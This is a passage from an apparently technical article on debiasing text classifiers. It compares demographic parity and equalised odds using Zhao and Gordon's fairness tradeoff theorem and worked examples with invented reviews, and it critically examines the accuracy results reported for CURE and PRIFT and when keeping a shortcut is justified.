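A classifier that uses only content still makes predictions that correlate with style. In the original example, it labels 78% of the formal reviews positive and 22% of the informal ones, because formal reviews really are positive more often. Requiring the two shares to be equal is stricter than requiring the classifier to ignore style. Fairness researchers call this stricter requirement demographic parity. If an embedding contains no information about style, every head that uses it must meet this requirement.

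Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier's predictions are independent of a two-valued attribute, its error rates on the two groups defined by that attribute add up to at least the difference between the groups' rates of positive labels.

Suppose the classifier labels the same share q of reviews positive in each style. Since 90% of the formal reviews and 10% of the informal ones are positive, it must mislabel at least |0.9 − q| of the formal reviews and |q − 0.1| of the informal ones. These two error rates add up to at least 0.8 for any q. Each style has 500 reviews, so the overall error rate is the average of the two, which is at least 40%, and accuracy is at most 60%.

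Even a classifier that could identify every review's sentiment could not do better. With q = 0.5, it would have to label 200 positive formal reviews negative and 200 negative informal reviews positive. With the 85% content cue, the highest possible accuracy is about 58%.

Partial independence reduces accuracy less. Zhao and Gordon show that the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates falls by the remaining gap between their shares of positive predictions. In the example, accuracy can be at most 60% plus half that gap, so a gap of 50 percentage points allows 85%. The limit does not apply to LEACE, which blocks only linear probes and, in the noise-free example, leaves the sentiment of every review recoverable.

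The theorem does not always imply a loss of accuracy. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, while training an adversary to predict the person's gender from the network's last hidden layer. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a difference of 19.7 percentage points.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of men's and women's error rates | Gap in positive predictions |
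|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Without debiasing, the errors already added up to more than 0.197, so the theorem did not require them to rise. Debiasing removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but barely reduced the gap further. But if a sentiment classifier is 95% accurate in both styles, its error rates add up to only 0.10, so full independence from style would lower its accuracy if the label rates differed by more than 0.10.

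### Which independence to require

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses two alternatives that a perfect classifier can always satisfy. One of them, accuracy parity, requires equal error rates in both styles. It does not rule out the shortcut in the invented reviews, because the rule "formal means positive" is wrong for exactly 10% of the reviews in each style.

Equalised odds requires that reviews with the same label have the same share of positive predictions in both styles. The formality rule fails because it classifies every formal positive review as positive and every informal positive review as negative. The content cue passes because, in either style, it classifies 85% of positive reviews and 15% of negative ones as positive. Equalised odds therefore allows the full 85% accuracy in the example, compared with about 58% under demographic parity.

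But equalised odds is not always the right requirement either. The goal is usually counterfactual invariance, meaning that the prediction for a review would stay the same if its style were different. Developers rarely have every review in several styles, so they often enforce a statistical independence condition that an invariant classifier would satisfy. To choose the right condition, they need to know how the correlation arose. Eisenstein (2022) likewise argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that dealing with spurious correlations requires more clarity about how they arise in language data.

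In reviews with star ratings, the customer usually forms an opinion first and then writes the review to explain it. Critics may give lower ratings and write more formally than casual customers, but a critic and a casual customer with the same opinion may still describe it equally clearly. In that case, an invariant classifier satisfies equalised odds, meaning that it treats formal and casual reviews with the same rating alike.

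The item can instead cause the label, as in data Wang and Jordan consider, where annotators label what they perceive in an item. Suppose formal texts come from a website with lenient annotators and informal ones from a website with strict annotators. Both sites have equal shares of praise, mixed texts and complaints. The lenient annotators label mixed texts positive, and the strict ones label them negative.

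A classifier that ignores style and classifies only praise as positive satisfies demographic parity, because it classifies a third of the texts in each style as positive. But it violates equalised odds, because it finds all the informal texts labelled positive and only half of the formal ones. A penalty for violating equalised odds would push it to classify mixed texts as positive when they are formal, which is the shortcut the developer wants to remove.

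The right requirement also depends on how the dataset was assembled. Equalised odds is again the right one if a developer keeps mostly texts in which style and label agree, even if annotators labelled all the texts consistently. It also suits Yelp-Author-Style, where the rating determined how likely a review was to get each style.

CURE's training objective is closer to demographic parity, because it pushes the topic classifier to give every topic the same probability regardless of the text's sentiment. This seems to be the wrong target for reviews whose ratings came first, and fully reaching it could greatly reduce accuracy. In the invented data where 80% of food reviews and 20% of reviews about waiting times are positive, and both topics are equally common, accuracy could not exceed 70% under full parity. A classifier with 95% accuracy on such data must give positive labels to the two topics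 at rates at least 50 points apart.

### In-distribution accuracy after debiasing

The measured costs are much smaller than these limits. For CURE, Kocak and colleagues report that in-distribution accuracy rose in all six cases:

| Encoder | IMDB, no debiasing | IMDB, CURE | Yelp, no debiasing | Yelp, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 84.00% | 85.50% | 94.75% | 95.25% |
| MPNet | 87.33% | 88.83% | 92.75% | 95.00% |
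| RoBERTa | 88.50% | 89.67% | 93.75% | 94.75% |

If these tests have 600 film reviews and 400 Yelp sentences, as the scores suggest, each gain is two to nine more texts classified correctly. The results are good evidence that debiasing does not greatly reduce accuracy, but weak evidence that it improves accuracy.

PRIFT's average accuracy also rose on the two review datasets, from 92.00% to 93.16% on Yelp-Author-Style and from 95.38% to 95.79% on the beer reviews. The results on the other two datasets, which Gao and colleagues list alongside those of earlier methods, are less uniform:

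| Method | CivilComments, average accuracy | MultiNLI, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.60% | 82.40% |
| JTT | 91.10% | 78.60% |
| AFR | 89.80% | 81.40% |
| CCR | 90.00% | 80.72% |
| Group DRO | 88.90% | 81.40% |
| DFR | 87.20% | 82.10% |
| PRIFT | 91.29% | 84.11% |

Every method except PRIFT lost accuracy on both datasets, and PRIFT's gain on MultiNLI may come from its different encoder. Comparing PRIFT with and without Group DRO is fairer. Adding Group DRO lowered average accuracy on CivilComments from 92.01% to 91.29% but raised it on the other three datasets.

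On CivilComments, the drop in average accuracy may be due more to the rarity of toxic comments than to identity terms. About 11% of the training comments are toxic. If PRIFT's accuracy on toxic comments rose by 17 points, roughly its gain in the worst group, average accuracy would rise by 1.9 points if nothing else changed. For the average to fall by 1.3 points instead, PRIFT would have to wrongly flag an additional 3.6% of the non-toxic comments. Lowering the threshold for calling a comment toxic could have a similar effect.

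SCISSOR's cost is unknown, because Yang and colleagues report its accuracy only on the balanced clusters.

Their experiments show that debiasing can lower accuracy on a shifted test too. Besides reducing Llama's accuracy on GYAFC, IRM lowered the accuracy of Swin, an image classifier, from 84.54% to 76.92% on chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues suspect that IRM puts too much weight on features that stay the same across environments and so neglects other useful ones. These losses are hard to attribute to giving up a shortcut, because the tests were designed to make the shortcut useless.

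### Why the cost looks small or negative

On an in-distribution test, a debiased classifier cannot be more accurate than the best possible classifier, which can already use or ignore any cue. If accuracy rises after debiasing, either the baseline was not the best possible classifier or the rise is due to chance.

One likely reason for CURE's accuracy gain is that its added layers give it capacity the baseline lacks. The baseline may also be undertrained. A few more passes through the data or a better learning rate might raise its accuracy by a point, about the size of CURE's average gain. To measure debiasing's effect on accuracy fairly, a developer would have to give both versions the same layers and tune them equally on in-distribution data.

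Accuracy also falls less when the removed correlation is weak. In the example with clear and vague reviews, ignoring a style cue as weak as the one in Yelp-Author-Style lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. A better encoder could easily offset a loss that small, so PRIFT's small gain doesn't show that removing a stronger correlation wouldn't lower accuracy.

Kocak and colleagues also do not say which of CURE's two modes produced its in-distribution scores. One mode removes the shortcut, and the other strengthens it. They recommend the strengthening mode for in-distribution data, and if they used it here, the scores do not measure the cost of debiasing.

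### CURE's margin experiment

The margin M in CURE's debiasing loss sets how much the original and filtered embeddings may differ. To strengthen the shortcut instead of removing it, the debiasing module pushes the two apart with the loss

max(0, cosine similarity − M).

In both modes, M = 0 is the strictest setting. At M = 1, the strengthening loss is always zero, and the removal loss is zero unless the similarity is negative.

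Kocak and colleagues varied M and kept the other settings fixed. They tested removing the shortcut on the shifted test set and strengthening it on the in-distribution test set. As M rose, accuracy declined unevenly for all three encoders on both datasets. They conclude that developers can use M to control the shortcut quantitatively.

The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. If M controlled the shortcut, strengthening the shortcut should raise in-distribution accuracy and lower shifted accuracy, and removing it should tend to do the opposite. The team tested each mode only on the data where it was meant to help, so a general improvement in the classifier could produce the same curves. The strengthening loss also rewards any difference between the two vectors. If the extractor removed some grammatical information along with the topic, the module can push the vectors apart by emphasising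 grammar.

### When a shortcut is worth keeping

Kocak and colleagues argue that developers should sometimes keep a shortcut. One of their examples is the link between humour and praise in film reviews, which is arguably part of the task. Their argument is stronger for a classifier that will only ever process data with the same bias as its training data, such as a model trained on one hospital's records and used in that hospital.

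In the invented reviews, as long as style agrees with sentiment 90% of the time, the classifier that uses style makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 reviews, while the content cue makes 150. Ignoring style also makes some predictions unreliable. When the content cue labels a formal review positive, it is right 98% of the time, but for informal reviews it is right only 39% of the time, because few of them are positive. Zhao and Gordon cite a theorem by Alexandra Chouldechova that makes this difference in reliability unavoidable under equalised odds, if the classifier is imperfect and label rates differ between groups.

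The main argument against keeping the shortcut is that all 100 of its mistakes fall on people who praise informally or complain formally, and the classifier gets every one of their reviews wrong. The content cue makes more mistakes in total but spreads them evenly, misclassifying 15% of each group's reviews. A business might accept concentrated errors in restaurant reviews, but a toxicity filter with the same problem could repeatedly remove harmless posts by speakers of one dialect. In the X-ray study of collapsed lungs, a classifier that relied on chest tubes could miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

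The bias can also change after deployment. A review site may attract new customers, or a hospital may buy new equipment or change its treatment rules. In the example, the accuracy of the classifier that follows style equals the share of reviews in which style and sentiment agree. Its advantage disappears once that share falls from 90% in training to below 85%.

A developer who is unsure whether the correlation will last can calculate how confident they need to be to keep the shortcut. Suppose agreement either stays at 90% or falls to 50% because the correlation disappears. If p is the probability that the correlation lasts, keeping the shortcut gives an expected accuracy of 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p), which exceeds 85% only if p is above 87.5%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, so a developer who also wants to avoid concentrating them in one group would need to be more confident.
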